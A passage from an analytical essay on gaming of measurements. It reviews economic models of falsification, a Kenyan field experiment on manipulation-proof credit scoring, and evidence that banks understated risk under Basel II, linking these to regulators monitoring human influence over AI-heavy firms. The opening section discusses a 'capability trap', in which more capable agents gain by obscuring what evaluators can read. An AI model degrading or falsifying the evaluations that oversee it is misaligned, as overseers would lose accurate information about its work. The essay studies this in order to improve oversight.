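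Wang and Huang conjecture that a threshold of capability separates the two regimes. A weak agent has few resources, and its first units of effort are very productive, so it does best by working. A stronger agent with the same aims has already run into diminishing returns on work and may gain more by degrading the evaluation. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave people worse off than a less capable one would. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap.

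The worked example can produce such a trap. Suppose the score-driven agent can spend 3 units of effort to make one of the two measured dimensions unreadable, and evaluators assume a dimension they can't read is as good as the one they can. With a budget of B, honest work scores √(2B), while obscuring a dimension scores 2√(B − 3), which is higher once B exceeds 6. At that point the agent stops working on the obscured dimension, and its real output drops from 3.46 to 1.73. Output doesn't recover until the budget reaches 15.

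But whether obscuring a dimension benefits an agent depends on how evaluators treat what they can't read. If they give no credit for it, no agent gains by obscuring, however capable it is. If they give a fixed credit of 2 points, agents with budgets between about 3.3 and 14.7 gain by obscuring, while more capable agents do honest work instead.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not proved the conjecture. A single threshold requires the net benefit of manipulation to keep rising with capability, which they have not shown in general. A more basic problem is that, in the model their proofs cover, an agent loses reward whenever a dimension drops out of the evaluation, so it has no reason to want that. The benefit of manipulation has to come from an extra assumption about how evaluators respond, which Wang and Huang don't spell out.

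They also assume that evaluation never gets easier as agents become more capable, because more capable agents produce more complex work. They describe this as plausible but not undeniable. An architect who can design a more complicated building can also draw clearer plans if the client insists on them. Regulators could likewise count unreadable evidence against whoever supplies it, which would deal with obscurity but not with a convincing forgery.

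### Muddled information

Falsification does less damage if everyone is equally good at it. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study actors who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push their action above that level. Observers see only the final action. As the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, that action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

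In a simplified version, each company's score is its true quality plus the stakes divided by its cost of gaming. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the stakes are 0.5. Half the companies have a gaming cost of 1 and half have a cost of 2, regardless of their quality. Gaming therefore raises scores by 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The gap between the groups is small compared with the differences in quality, so scores correlate at 0.99 with quality.

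If AI makes gaming ten times cheaper for every company, scores are too high by either 5 or 2.5, and the correlation falls to 0.62. Every company has become better at gaming by the same factor, but the difference in score inflation between good and bad gamers has grown from 0.25 to 2.5.

Only the ratio of stakes to gaming costs matters here, so a regulator could restore the correlation of 0.99 by cutting the stakes to a tenth. But lowering the stakes means doing less with the information. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes this trade-off for a decision-maker who wants to match each actor's treatment to its true quality. The more weight she puts on the score, the more actors game it. If she kept re-estimating how scores relate to quality until the weight stopped changing, she would end up with a weight above the best one. In one illustration, re-estimation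 settles at 0.7 and the best weight is 0.6. To stay at 0.6, she has to commit to using less of the information than she has, because the data she collects at that weight would seem to justify 0.75.

The table applies their formula to the same two groups of companies. In the first column of results, the stakes stay at 0.5. In the other two, the regulator chooses the best weight, which determines the stakes. Those two columns show how much of the squared error she avoids compared with treating all companies alike.

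| Cost of gaming | Correlation at fixed stakes | Best weight on the score | Error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.91 | 95% |
| Ten times cheaper | 0.62 | 0.37 | 49% |
| A hundred times cheaper | 0.08 | 0.09 | 13% |

If the regulator keeps lowering the stakes, the score doesn't suddenly become worthless at any level of capability. A regulator with legal authority might manage that, but competing investors probably wouldn't. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that made too little use of credit scores would lose out to its rivals. Publicity can also make a score less informative, since *Muddled Information* shows that letting more observers see an action can make it less informative to those who already rely on it.

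The calculation assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a case in Brazil where higher stakes improved a measure. Similar students took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. Yet scores on that exam predicted college performance better. Students who prepare more may also have traits that help them in college.

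For indicators of human influence, the relationship could easily be reversed, since companies that have handed most decisions to AI may also be the best at gaming. Suppose a company with a true quality of 1 has a gaming cost of 2, and a heavily automated company with a quality of −1 has a gaming cost of 1. At stakes of 0.5, they score 1.25 and −0.5, so the indicator ranks them correctly. If both gaming costs fall to a tenth of their original values, the scores become 3.5 and 4. The indicator then ranks the companies in the wrong order and fails even the most modest standard of resistance, although lowering the stakes would again restore the correct order.

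### Comparisons and trends

If all companies have the same gaming ability, their scores rise by the same amount, and the ranking stays correct. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that an observer can then anticipate the distortion and subtract it. When ability differs, the observer can't distinguish a good company that games a little from a worse one that games a lot. Differences in ability between companies therefore matter more for comparing them than how far they are ahead of the regulator.

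Monitoring human influence is harder because it requires comparing scores over time. Suppose every company's gaming cost falls from 1 to 0.1 over ten years while the stakes stay at 0.5, and true human influence falls by 2 points at each company. The inflation in each score grows from 0.5 to 5, so the average score rises by 2.5. The regulator ranks the companies perfectly every year and still concludes that human influence is growing. To correct the trend, she needs to know how far the gaming cost has fallen, which is hard to estimate when she understands the technology less well than the companies do.

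A second measurement with no stakes would help, because actors in Frankel and Kartik's model take their natural action when nothing depends on it. The regulator might survey employees anonymously and publish only national averages. No single company would gain much by distorting its own answers. But an industry that feared new regulation would still have a stake in the average, and its companies might coordinate their answers.

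### A field experiment in Kenya

Regulators could also measure directly how hard an indicator is to game and build that into the indicator. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to change how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

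The researchers first observed participants without incentives, then paid randomly chosen participants to change one behavior at a time (for example, 3 shillings for each text message they sent). The responses showed how hard each behavior was to manipulate. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th.

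Björkegren and colleagues then compared a standard machine-learning rule with a robust rule that took these costs into account. The standard rule for predicting income relied heavily on outgoing texts, because people with high incomes sent fewer of them. The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income, and other challenges rewarded them for appearing intelligent or active. The researchers randomly assigned which rule the app applied to each participant and whether the participant could see it.

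When participants could see the rule, the typical prediction error across all the challenges was $4.31 for the robust rule, 13 percent less than the $4.93 for the standard one. When the rules were secret, the errors were $3.80 and $4.00. Publishing the standard rule therefore raised its error by 23 percent, while replacing a secret standard rule with a published robust one raised the error by 8 percent.

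These gains are real but modest, and both rules made large errors relative to the average payout of about $3. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to game the rule. The comparison of published rules uses fewer than 500 weekly observations.

The experiment does show that measurers can prepare for gaming instead of just reacting to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a designer who re-estimated the rule after each round of gaming, in a case chosen to illustrate how standard methods can fail. The designer needed about a thousand rounds to approach the performance of the robust rule. When the designer used only data from the latest round, the rule swung back and forth and never settled. Regular revision, which worked well in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, is much less reliable when people respond strategically to every new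 version.

But the researchers knew which behaviors participants could change, and held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change them. They also asked 177 people, including economists and online workers, to predict how participants would respond. The manipulation costs implied by these predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs, though they were too low on average. Predicting what ordinary phone users will do for a few shillings is much easier than predicting the strategies of a more capable AI system. A regulator could hire people with similar AI systems to attack an indicator before using it, but the estimated costs would go out of date as those systems improved.

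### A test that expects cheating

Perez-Richet and Skreta ask how well a regulator can do if she designs a test with falsification in mind. In their model, a car meets or misses an emissions standard by some margin. The carmaker wants approval either way and can secretly make the car appear cleaner than it is, but the more it exaggerates, the more this costs.

The best test sets the passing mark above the real standard. Cars that comply by a small margin then have to cheat a little to pass, and the regulator wants them to, because she would approve them if she knew the truth. Cars that don't comply would have to cheat more.

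In one of the paper's illustrations, a car's true performance is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and the real standard is 0. When faking is expensive enough, the regulator can set the passing mark at 1, where faking would cost any noncompliant carmaker more than approval is worth. Every compliant car then passes and every other car fails, even though some carmakers cheat. Those who cheat are compliant carmakers whose true performance is below 1, and they may have to spend a lot on exaggerating it.

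If faking costs half as much, the regulator has to use a lottery. She approves compliant cars only 80 percent of the time, which makes passing less valuable and so discourages manufacturers of the worst cars from faking. She also gives some noncompliant cars a small chance of approval, at most 13 percent and about 4 percent on average across all noncompliant cars, so that their manufacturers have less to gain by cheating. If the cost of faking then falls by a further 90 percent, all these probabilities also fall by 90 percent. The regulator still approves very few noncompliant cars, but she rejects 92 percent of the compliant ones, and once faking is free she can't learn anything from the test.

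These results rest on several assumptions:

- The regulator knows what every lie costs, and carmakers whose cars perform equally well have the same costs.
- She announces the test in advance and sticks to it, including the lottery.
- One big lie never costs more than reaching the same result through two smaller ones.
- Carmakers can falsify what goes into the test but can't tamper with the test itself.

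A capability gap makes the assumptions about known costs and tampering especially less likely to hold. The model also assumes that the test would reveal the truth if nobody cheated, but no existing indicator of human influence meets that standard.

Regulators who can detect falsification can rely less on its being expensive. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a simpler model where cars are either good or bad, carmakers can only make them look better, and the regulator can observe exactly how a carmaker falsifies. She can then use several grades instead of a pass or fail, and stop trusting the weaker passing grades as soon as she sees falsification. This preserves at least half the benefit of full information even when faking costs the carmaker nothing. The result assumes perfect detection, though, and a falsifier more capable than the inspectors is likely to be the hardest to detect.

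## What did banks do when they were allowed to measure their own risk?

For decades, regulators have measured risk at large banks with fewer resources than the banks have. They decide how much capital a bank needs partly from the bank's own risk estimates, so a bank that reports less risk needs less capital. Researchers can eventually check these estimates against whether borrowers repaid or defaulted, an external reference point that measures of human influence lack.

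### Two ratios from one balance sheet

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. If a bank has assets of 1,000 and capital of 48, its assets can lose 48 before it owes more than it owns. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout leave other people with part of the losses. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

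A risk weight scales each asset by its estimated risk. If the average weight at this bank is 60 percent, its risk-weighted assets are 600, and its risk-weighted capital ratio is 48 divided by 600, or 8 percent. Its leverage ratio ignores risk, so it is 48 divided by 1,000, or 4.8 percent.

Suppose the average weight falls to 40 percent. Risk-weighted assets fall to 400 and the risk-weighted capital ratio rises to 12 percent, while the leverage ratio stays at 4.8 percent. If the minimum risk-weighted ratio is 8 percent, the bank can expand its assets to 1,500 without raising any capital. Its leverage ratio is then 3.2 percent, so a loss of 3.2 percent on its assets would wipe out its capital.

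The lower weight may be accurate. A bank that replaces business loans with safe government bonds needs less capital, and only the risk-weighted ratio reflects that. The risk-weighted ratio has better coverage than the leverage ratio, but it depends on someone's estimate of the risk.

### From five risk weights to hundreds of thousands

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed its first accord, Basel I, in 1988. Haldane and Madouros note in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 Bank of England speech, that it was 30 pages long and had only five risk weights, so anyone could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. Cash had a weight of zero, home mortgages 50 percent and ordinary business loans 100 percent. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, so a business loan of 100 required 8 of capital.

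The weight was the same whether the business was thriving or nearly bankrupt, but the riskier borrower paid more interest, so banks could earn more by making riskier loans. This is an example of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging business so that it requires less capital for the risk involved. Haldane (2013), in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, gives two others. In the 1990s banks bought large amounts of government debt with a weight of zero, and in the 2000s they offered 364-day credit lines, which also had a weight of zero. It is less clear how common such behavior was, since Haldane also cites a study of the move to Basel I that found little sign of a general shift toward risk.

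Regulators responded by making the weights more precise. In 1996 they let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Basel II, which the committee agreed in 2004, extended this to the risk that borrowers default. It was 347 pages long, and Haldane estimates that the number of risk weights at a large bank rose from five to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions.

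Regulators had good reasons to let banks measure their own risk. A bank knows far more about its borrowers than a supervisor can, and if each loan's capital requirement matched its risk, banks would gain nothing by seeking out the riskiest loans in a category. Regulators also wanted banks to improve their risk management, so they set requirements slightly lower for banks that used their own models. Haldane compares this arrangement to letting students mark their own exams.

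Regulators took precautions. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank then had to check it against actual defaults every year. Once supervisors had approved a model for a loan portfolio, the bank could not exempt individual loans.

### The same borrower at two banks

In *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks after Basel II took effect there in 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted internal models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for a time each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that still had fixed weights. The banks reported a default probability for both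 kinds of loan.

Suppose a firm borrows from two of these banks, and only one has approval for the relevant model. Both banks estimate the chance that the firm will default within a year, but a low estimate immediately lowers the capital requirement only for the bank with approval. The other bank's estimate is close to the measurement without stakes that Frankel and Kartik's model suggests as a check.

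In the 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower for the same firm in the same year when those probabilities determined the capital requirement. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how optimistic each bank was in a given year. Actual defaults also suggested underreporting. From 2008 to 2012, the banks' average estimated default probability for loans under the model-based approach was 1.8 percent, but 2.6 percent defaulted. For loans with fixed risk weights, the average estimate was 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted.

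Yet the banks charged more interest on the model-based loans, 8.8 percent on average compared with 7.9 percent for the others. The model-based loans also had higher rates when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year.

Interest rates help reveal what a bank really believes about a borrower's risk, because understating the risk to a supervisor saves the bank capital, but understating it when pricing the loan loses money. For example, if a borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a given year and the bank would lose half the loan, it needs to charge 1 percent a year just to cover expected losses. If the bank believed the chance was 1 percent, it could charge half a point less and win business from competitors. Banks that really believed their model-based borrowers were safer would have had no obvious reason to charge them more.

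This evidence has limits. The German credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and firms' total interest payments. They could do this for only 11,759 of roughly 297,000 yearly loan observations. Rates may also differ for reasons other than the borrower's risk of default. Model-based loans defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery, which counts against one such reason, that they deserved a higher rate because they tended to default together in bad times.

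### Where the underreporting was largest

Under the Basel II formula, the risk weight rises steeply at very low default probabilities and more slowly at higher ones. A bank therefore saves the most capital by understating default probabilities for borrowers that already look safe. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported default probability and compared the capital required under the reported figures with the capital that actual defaults would have required.

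| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per 100 of unsecured loans, as reported | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

For all four groups together, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

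Some of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by an imperfect estimate puts many of the most optimistic errors in the group rated safest. But honest errors should also have led banks to overestimate defaults in the group rated riskiest, and they underestimated defaults there too. In a cleaner test, which compares model-based with fixed-weight loans, underreporting was also greater for safer firms, but the difference was much smaller. The gap was about 7 percent larger for a fairly safe firm than for a fairly risky one.

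Banks with less capital had more to gain from understating risk, and they reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same firm in the same year. The gap between risk weights and actual losses was also wider where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves, which counts against the idea that rigid rules had prevented banks from correcting their models.

The problem was in new loans, since an existing loan's reported default probability hardly changed when it moved to the model-based approach. Banks underestimated defaults more on loans they made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans with fixed weights showed no such change. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts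 about a firm's managers, but they stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

A more innocent explanation is that each bank won business from the borrowers its model happened to overrate. New loans would then look too safe even if nobody had deliberately understated their risk. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but it doesn't easily explain why the banks charged these borrowers more.

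The approved models still distinguished firms that would default from firms that wouldn't, and did so better than the models awaiting approval. They met the weakest standard of resistance to gaming, because a higher reported probability of default meant a riskier borrower on average. But a capital requirement depends on how risky each loan is, not just on how the loans rank, so a bank can rank its borrowers perfectly and hold too little capital against all of them.

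Competition made the problem worse. The banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that didn't, so the banks that were underreporting their risk gained market share.

### What happened after approval in 21 countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, looked at whole banks instead of individual loans. They followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries, all of which eventually received approval to use internal models. They found that average risk weights fell after approval. In the 2013 version, the fall was 2.9 percentage points, from 51.5 to 48.6 percent. For an average bank with unchanged capital, this raised the risk-weighted capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 percent.

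A fall in risk weights doesn't prove gaming. Banks might have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately or used models with honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested what each explanation would predict:

- Risk weights fell most at weakly capitalized banks, which had the strongest incentive to lower them.
- They fell less in countries with stronger external audits, and more where one supervisor had to oversee many banks with models. Honest mistakes should depend much less on who is watching.
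- Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand if they had not adopted internal models. It didn't rise at those that had, and it fell at the weakly capitalized ones.
- Weakly capitalized banks did not see more of their loans go bad after approval, as they should have if their models were unusually poor. But they may just have been slower to admit that loans had gone bad.

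The main weakness is the limited data on what the banks owned. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for different kinds of loans, their sample shrank to 148 yearly observations, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect remained for weakly capitalized banks, but that test counted most banks as weakly capitalized, excluding only those whose capital was more than one standard deviation above average. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that gaming explains part of the fall and that the other explanations may account for some of it too.

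Over a much longer period, the average risk weight at 17 large international banks also fell, from over 70 percent in 1993 to below 40 percent in 2011, according to Haldane. Given the financial crisis, he doubts that the banks' assets had become half as risky, and he notes that leverage ratios predicted bank failures at least as well as risk-weighted capital ratios did. But the decline began long before banks could use internal models for default risk, so those models can't fully explain it.

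### The industry's reply

Banks replied that different risk weights mostly reflect different risks. Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016), commissioned by a trade association for European banks and other financial firms, attributes 75 percent of the variation to differences in risk. But the source of that figure, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), gives it as "up to three quarters". The rest of the variation came from the practices of both banks and supervisors, so not all of it was gaming.

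Even if the figure is right, banks could still be underreporting risk. Suppose two banks should have average risk weights of 40 and 80 percent, but each reports three quarters of its true weight, 30 and 60. All the variation between them reflects real differences in risk, yet both hold too little capital. The figure measures how much banks differ from one another, while Behn and colleagues compared reported risk with actual defaults.

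The Basel Committee also asked 32 banks to assess many of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Starting from a capital ratio of 10 percent, these disagreements would move the ratio by less than 1 percentage point for most banks and by about 2 points for the most extreme. Differences in the borrowers themselves can't explain these gaps, but honest disagreement can, especially when the borrowers rarely default.

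Europe Economics also tested for gaming directly. It found no link between the changes banks made to their models and whether they were short of capital or faced high capital costs, and it called the accusation unproven. But a study of model changes could easily miss the pattern in the German data, where banks underreported risk mainly on new loans, without lowering their estimates for existing ones.

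The German study is the best evidence against the industry's argument because it compares estimates for the same firm, which rules out differences between borrowers. The study of 21 countries suggests that the problem extended beyond Germany, but it controls much less well for what banks owned. Neither study shows how much of the worldwide variation in risk weights came from gaming. Europe Economics argues that honest disagreement was probably greatest in the early years of Basel II, and the data in both studies come from that period. Regulators have since limited how far internal models can lower a bank's capital requirement.

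### Information, resources or skill

The banks' most important advantage was that they knew their borrowers and what they charged them, while supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Supervisors therefore couldn't compare those rates with the risk banks reported, which is the comparison that most strongly suggests banks knew about the risk they weren't reporting. But the researchers inferred the rates from data that Germany's central bank already held, so the authorities could have obtained some of the missing information.

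Banks' greater resources added to their advantage over supervisors. Many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to check hundreds of models across different banks. Supervisors also checked the models one at a time, which makes moderate underreporting very hard to detect. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 1 percent for a portfolio of 1,000 loans, and the true figure is 1.3 percent. The supervisor expects 10 defaults and sees about 13. Even if the bank's estimate were correct and defaults were independent, 13 or more would occur in about one year in five. With 100,000 such loans, the supervisor would expect 1,000 defaults and see about 1,300, which chance could not plausibly explain. Behn and colleagues could detect the pattern because they pooled almost 240,000 yearly observations of model-based loans.

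There is much less evidence that the banks were more skillful than their supervisors. Large banks could hire consultants and lawyers to help with the rules, but a bank doesn't need an especially clever model to be optimistic about new borrowers. The supervisors may also have lacked motivation. Behn and colleagues say their results could mean either that supervisors failed to notice the underreporting or that they had come to serve the banks' interests.

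A company that relies heavily on AI would have the same two advantages over a regulator who monitors human influence. It would know which recommendations its staff really examine, and it could produce more records than the regulator could check. Being better at finding loopholes would also help, though the German banks may have needed little of that skill.

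## Do simple rules stay informative once they are enforced?

A leverage ratio needs no estimate of risk, so a bank can't improve it with an optimistic model of its borrowers. After the financial crisis, Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators should rely on the leverage ratio much more. Their main evidence was that before the crisis it had more accurately predicted which large banks would fail than the risk-weighted ratio had.

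But all of those banks had to meet a minimum risk-weighted ratio, while most had never had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. A measure may well be informative when nobody has a reason to improve it. Testing whether the leverage ratio stays informative under enforcement requires banks that already had to meet a minimum, as those in the United States did.

### A ranking that reversed

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if the authorities had to wind it up, restructure it or rescue it, which happened to 37 of them. The risk-weighted capital ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

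The speech presents this as evidence that simple rules beat complex ones. But Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a fuller account of the same research that first appeared in 2014, point out that banks still calculated their 2006 ratios under Basel I. The measure that did badly was therefore the old rule with a handful of risk weights, so the comparison provides very little evidence about Basel II's internal models. It may provide more evidence about gaming, because banks had been working around Basel I's weights for almost two decades.

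The second sample consisted of about 8,500 US banks, mostly small regional ones, of which 442 failed from 2007 onward. The ranking reversed in this sample. The risk-weighted ratio was a highly significant predictor of failure, while the leverage ratio's estimated effect was in the expected direction but not significant even by a lenient standard. With 442 failures in the sample, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the leverage ratio's weak result.

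Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets that a risk-weighted ratio would at least partly reveal. Alternatively, small banks make simpler loans, whose risks may be easier to capture with risk weights.

To help decide between these explanations, they tested whether complicated methods do better when the banks are simple. They tried to predict failures from five standard indicators that supervisors use, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash). A model fitted to 100 banks with all five indicators predicted failures at other banks less well than any one indicator did, and less well than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, the full model beat that assumption but still predicted less well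 than the liquidity indicator alone.

This weakens the idea that complexity is an advantage when banks are simple, and makes the explanation based on US regulation more plausible. But the test compares five indicators with one and doesn't show whether Basel's risk weights happened to suit the loans of small American banks, so it can't rule out the other explanation.

### Overfitting and gaming

Most of the evidence that Haldane and Madouros present for simple rules has nothing to do with gaming. It concerns overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to limited data that it treats accidents as patterns. Aikman and colleagues explain the problem by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

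prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates change from one sample of data to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A complex model usually has less bias than a simple one, but it has more numbers to estimate, so its variance can be much larger when data are scarce.

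Suppose a regulator has records of 1,000 loans, 10 in each of 100 categories. The true default rate is 1 percent in half the categories and 3 percent in the others. If she estimates each category separately, her estimates will typically be wrong by more than 4 percentage points, because a single default among 10 loans gives an estimate of 10 percent. If she ignores the categories and uses the overall rate of about 2 percent, she will be wrong by only about 1 point. Separate estimates become more accurate only when she has about 200 loans in each category.

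Haldane and Madouros found a more extreme result with artificial data that resembled daily stock returns. They knew which kind of statistical process had generated the data, so they could compare models of the correct form with simpler ones. With less than about two years of data, a simple model predicted the size of price swings better than a model of the correct form. The correct form needed more than 400 years of data to overtake a much simpler one.

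These are good reasons to distrust a detailed formula even if every bank is honest. They apply especially to human influence, because there is no long record of societies losing it that could be used to estimate the weights in an elaborate index. But the researchers' choice of model had no effect on the simulated prices. Aikman and colleagues ran similar simulations of capital requirements and acknowledge that these leave out how banks respond to the rules.

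A simple rule is harder to game when it leaves out inputs that the measured party controls. A leverage ratio, for example, doesn't use a bank's own estimates of default probability. Having few categories isn't enough, since Basel I had only a few risk weights and banks still exploited the zero weights it gave some assets. A short rule can even be easier to plan around, because the bank knows exactly what will count.

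### Several ratios read together

Aikman and colleagues extended the first comparison to 11 indicators and 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. For each indicator, they found the cutoff that best separated failures from survivors. The leverage ratio's best cutoff was 4.15 percent. Of the banks that later failed, 74 percent were below it, compared with 35 percent of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of about 22 points.

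They also built a short decision tree that asks up to four questions about a bank:

1. Is its leverage ratio below about 4.1 percent? If so, it gets a red flag.
2. Is the stock-market value of its shares less than 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets? If so, it gets a red flag.
3. Has it borrowed less than $177 billion from financial markets and other institutions? If so, it gets a green flag.
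4. Are its retail loans less than about 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, it gets a green flag, and otherwise a red one.

The tree flagged 82 percent of the failures, but also half of the survivors. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent. The bank's other capital measure and its deposits looked healthy, so a method that averaged the indicators might have given a weaker warning. The tree missed Wachovia, a US bank with a leverage ratio of 5.6 percent and plenty of deposits. Wachovia's large exposure to risky mortgages contributed to its downfall, and none of the four questions directly covers loan quality.

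The leverage ratio alone did slightly better than this tree when false alarms and missed failures are weighted equally. But missed failures are probably worse with banks of this size, which would make the tree preferable.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested a simpler way to combine indicators, using data on 76 large banks. Their rule flags a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted ratio or net stable funding ratio falls below the threshold for that ratio. The net stable funding ratio compares the funding a bank can count on for at least a year with the assets it can't quickly turn into cash.

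Buckmann and colleagues looked for the thresholds that produced the fewest false alarms for each share of failures a regulator might want to catch. Up to about 80 percent, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three ratios together. Above that, the three together gave fewer false alarms than any single ratio and allowed lower thresholds, as the table shows for a target of 85 percent.

| Ratio | Threshold if used alone | Threshold if used with the other two |
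|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

A regulator who relies on one ratio has to set its threshold high enough to catch banks whose real weakness lies elsewhere, which also catches many healthy banks. With three ratios, the regulator can set each threshold to catch the weakness that its ratio measures best.

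Part of this advantage is automatic. A regulator can make a three-threshold rule work like any one-threshold rule by setting two of the thresholds so low that no bank falls below them, so the three-threshold rule can never do worse on the data used to choose the thresholds. With only 76 banks, a few cases could also decide the outcome at high hit rates. The result broadly held when Buckmann and colleagues used data from 2005, but those data still came from the run-up to the same crisis. They also tested the rules on data not used to set the thresholds, and conclude that the evidence generally supports a small set of ratios.

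### Where the leverage ratio was already a target

Buckmann and colleagues divided their banks by region. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where regulators already enforced a leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio predicted it better in the rest of the world. Aikman and colleagues similarly found that the leverage ratio did relatively less well among the US banks in their sample.

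This is what Goodhart's law predicts. Regulators everywhere enforced a risk-weighted ratio, but the leverage ratio was also a target in only one region, where it did not outperform the risk-weighted ratio. In both regions, using both ratios worked better than using either alone.

The support for Goodhart's law is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because the studies share several authors, examine many of the same large banks and cover a single crisis. Splitting 76 banks by region also leaves small groups, and North America differed from other regions in more than its leverage rule. Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that banks there may have faced different risks. Accounting rules also let US banks offset some derivatives against each other, so they reported fewer assets, and therefore higher leverage ratios, than similar banks elsewhere. Aikman and colleagues adjusted for this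 where they could, and their main results hardly changed.

Enforcement can also make a ratio less informative without any gaming. Suppose 100 banks have a leverage ratio of 2 percent and 40 of them fail, while another 100 have a ratio of 5 percent and 10 of them fail. The ratio predicts failure well. If a regulator then forces the first group up to 5 percent and its failures also drop to 10, total failures fall from 50 to 20. The rule has worked, and as a result every bank has the same ratio, so it no longer helps predict which ones will fail.

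If the weaker banks instead respond by taking more risk, perhaps 25 of them fail. The rule has then prevented 15 failures instead of 30, but the ratio is just as uninformative, so we can't tell from the North American result how much gaming took place. The same would be true of a legal minimum for human influence, where an indicator that could no longer rank companies might still have raised the standard of the worst ones.

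Mariathasan and Merrouche ran a different kind of test in a 2012 version of their paper, using data on 589 banks in 16 countries. Of these, 178 went bankrupt or needed a rescue, takeover or forced merger between 2007 and 2010. A bank's average risk weight at the end of 2005, when few people expected a crisis, helped to predict whether it would fail, but the same measure a year later, when trouble was more visible, did not. The leverage ratio was informative only at the later date.

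Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that weak banks made their assets look safer as the pressure on them grew. They found the change mainly in countries that adopted Basel II early, and they attribute it to internal models. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because ratios from the end of 2006 generally still followed Basel I. Banks could have achieved a similar effect by moving into assets with low official weights. In either case, the risk-weighted measure became less informative as the stakes rose, while the leverage ratio, which most of these countries did not yet enforce, became more informative.

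There is also evidence that the leverage ratio stays somewhat informative once it is enforced. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite two studies of US banks, one covering the 1990s and the other 1984 to 2010, in which leverage and risk-weighted ratios predicted failure about equally well. US banks had a leverage requirement for much of that time. This fits Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when used for control better than Strathern's claim that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

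### What banks do to meet a leverage ratio

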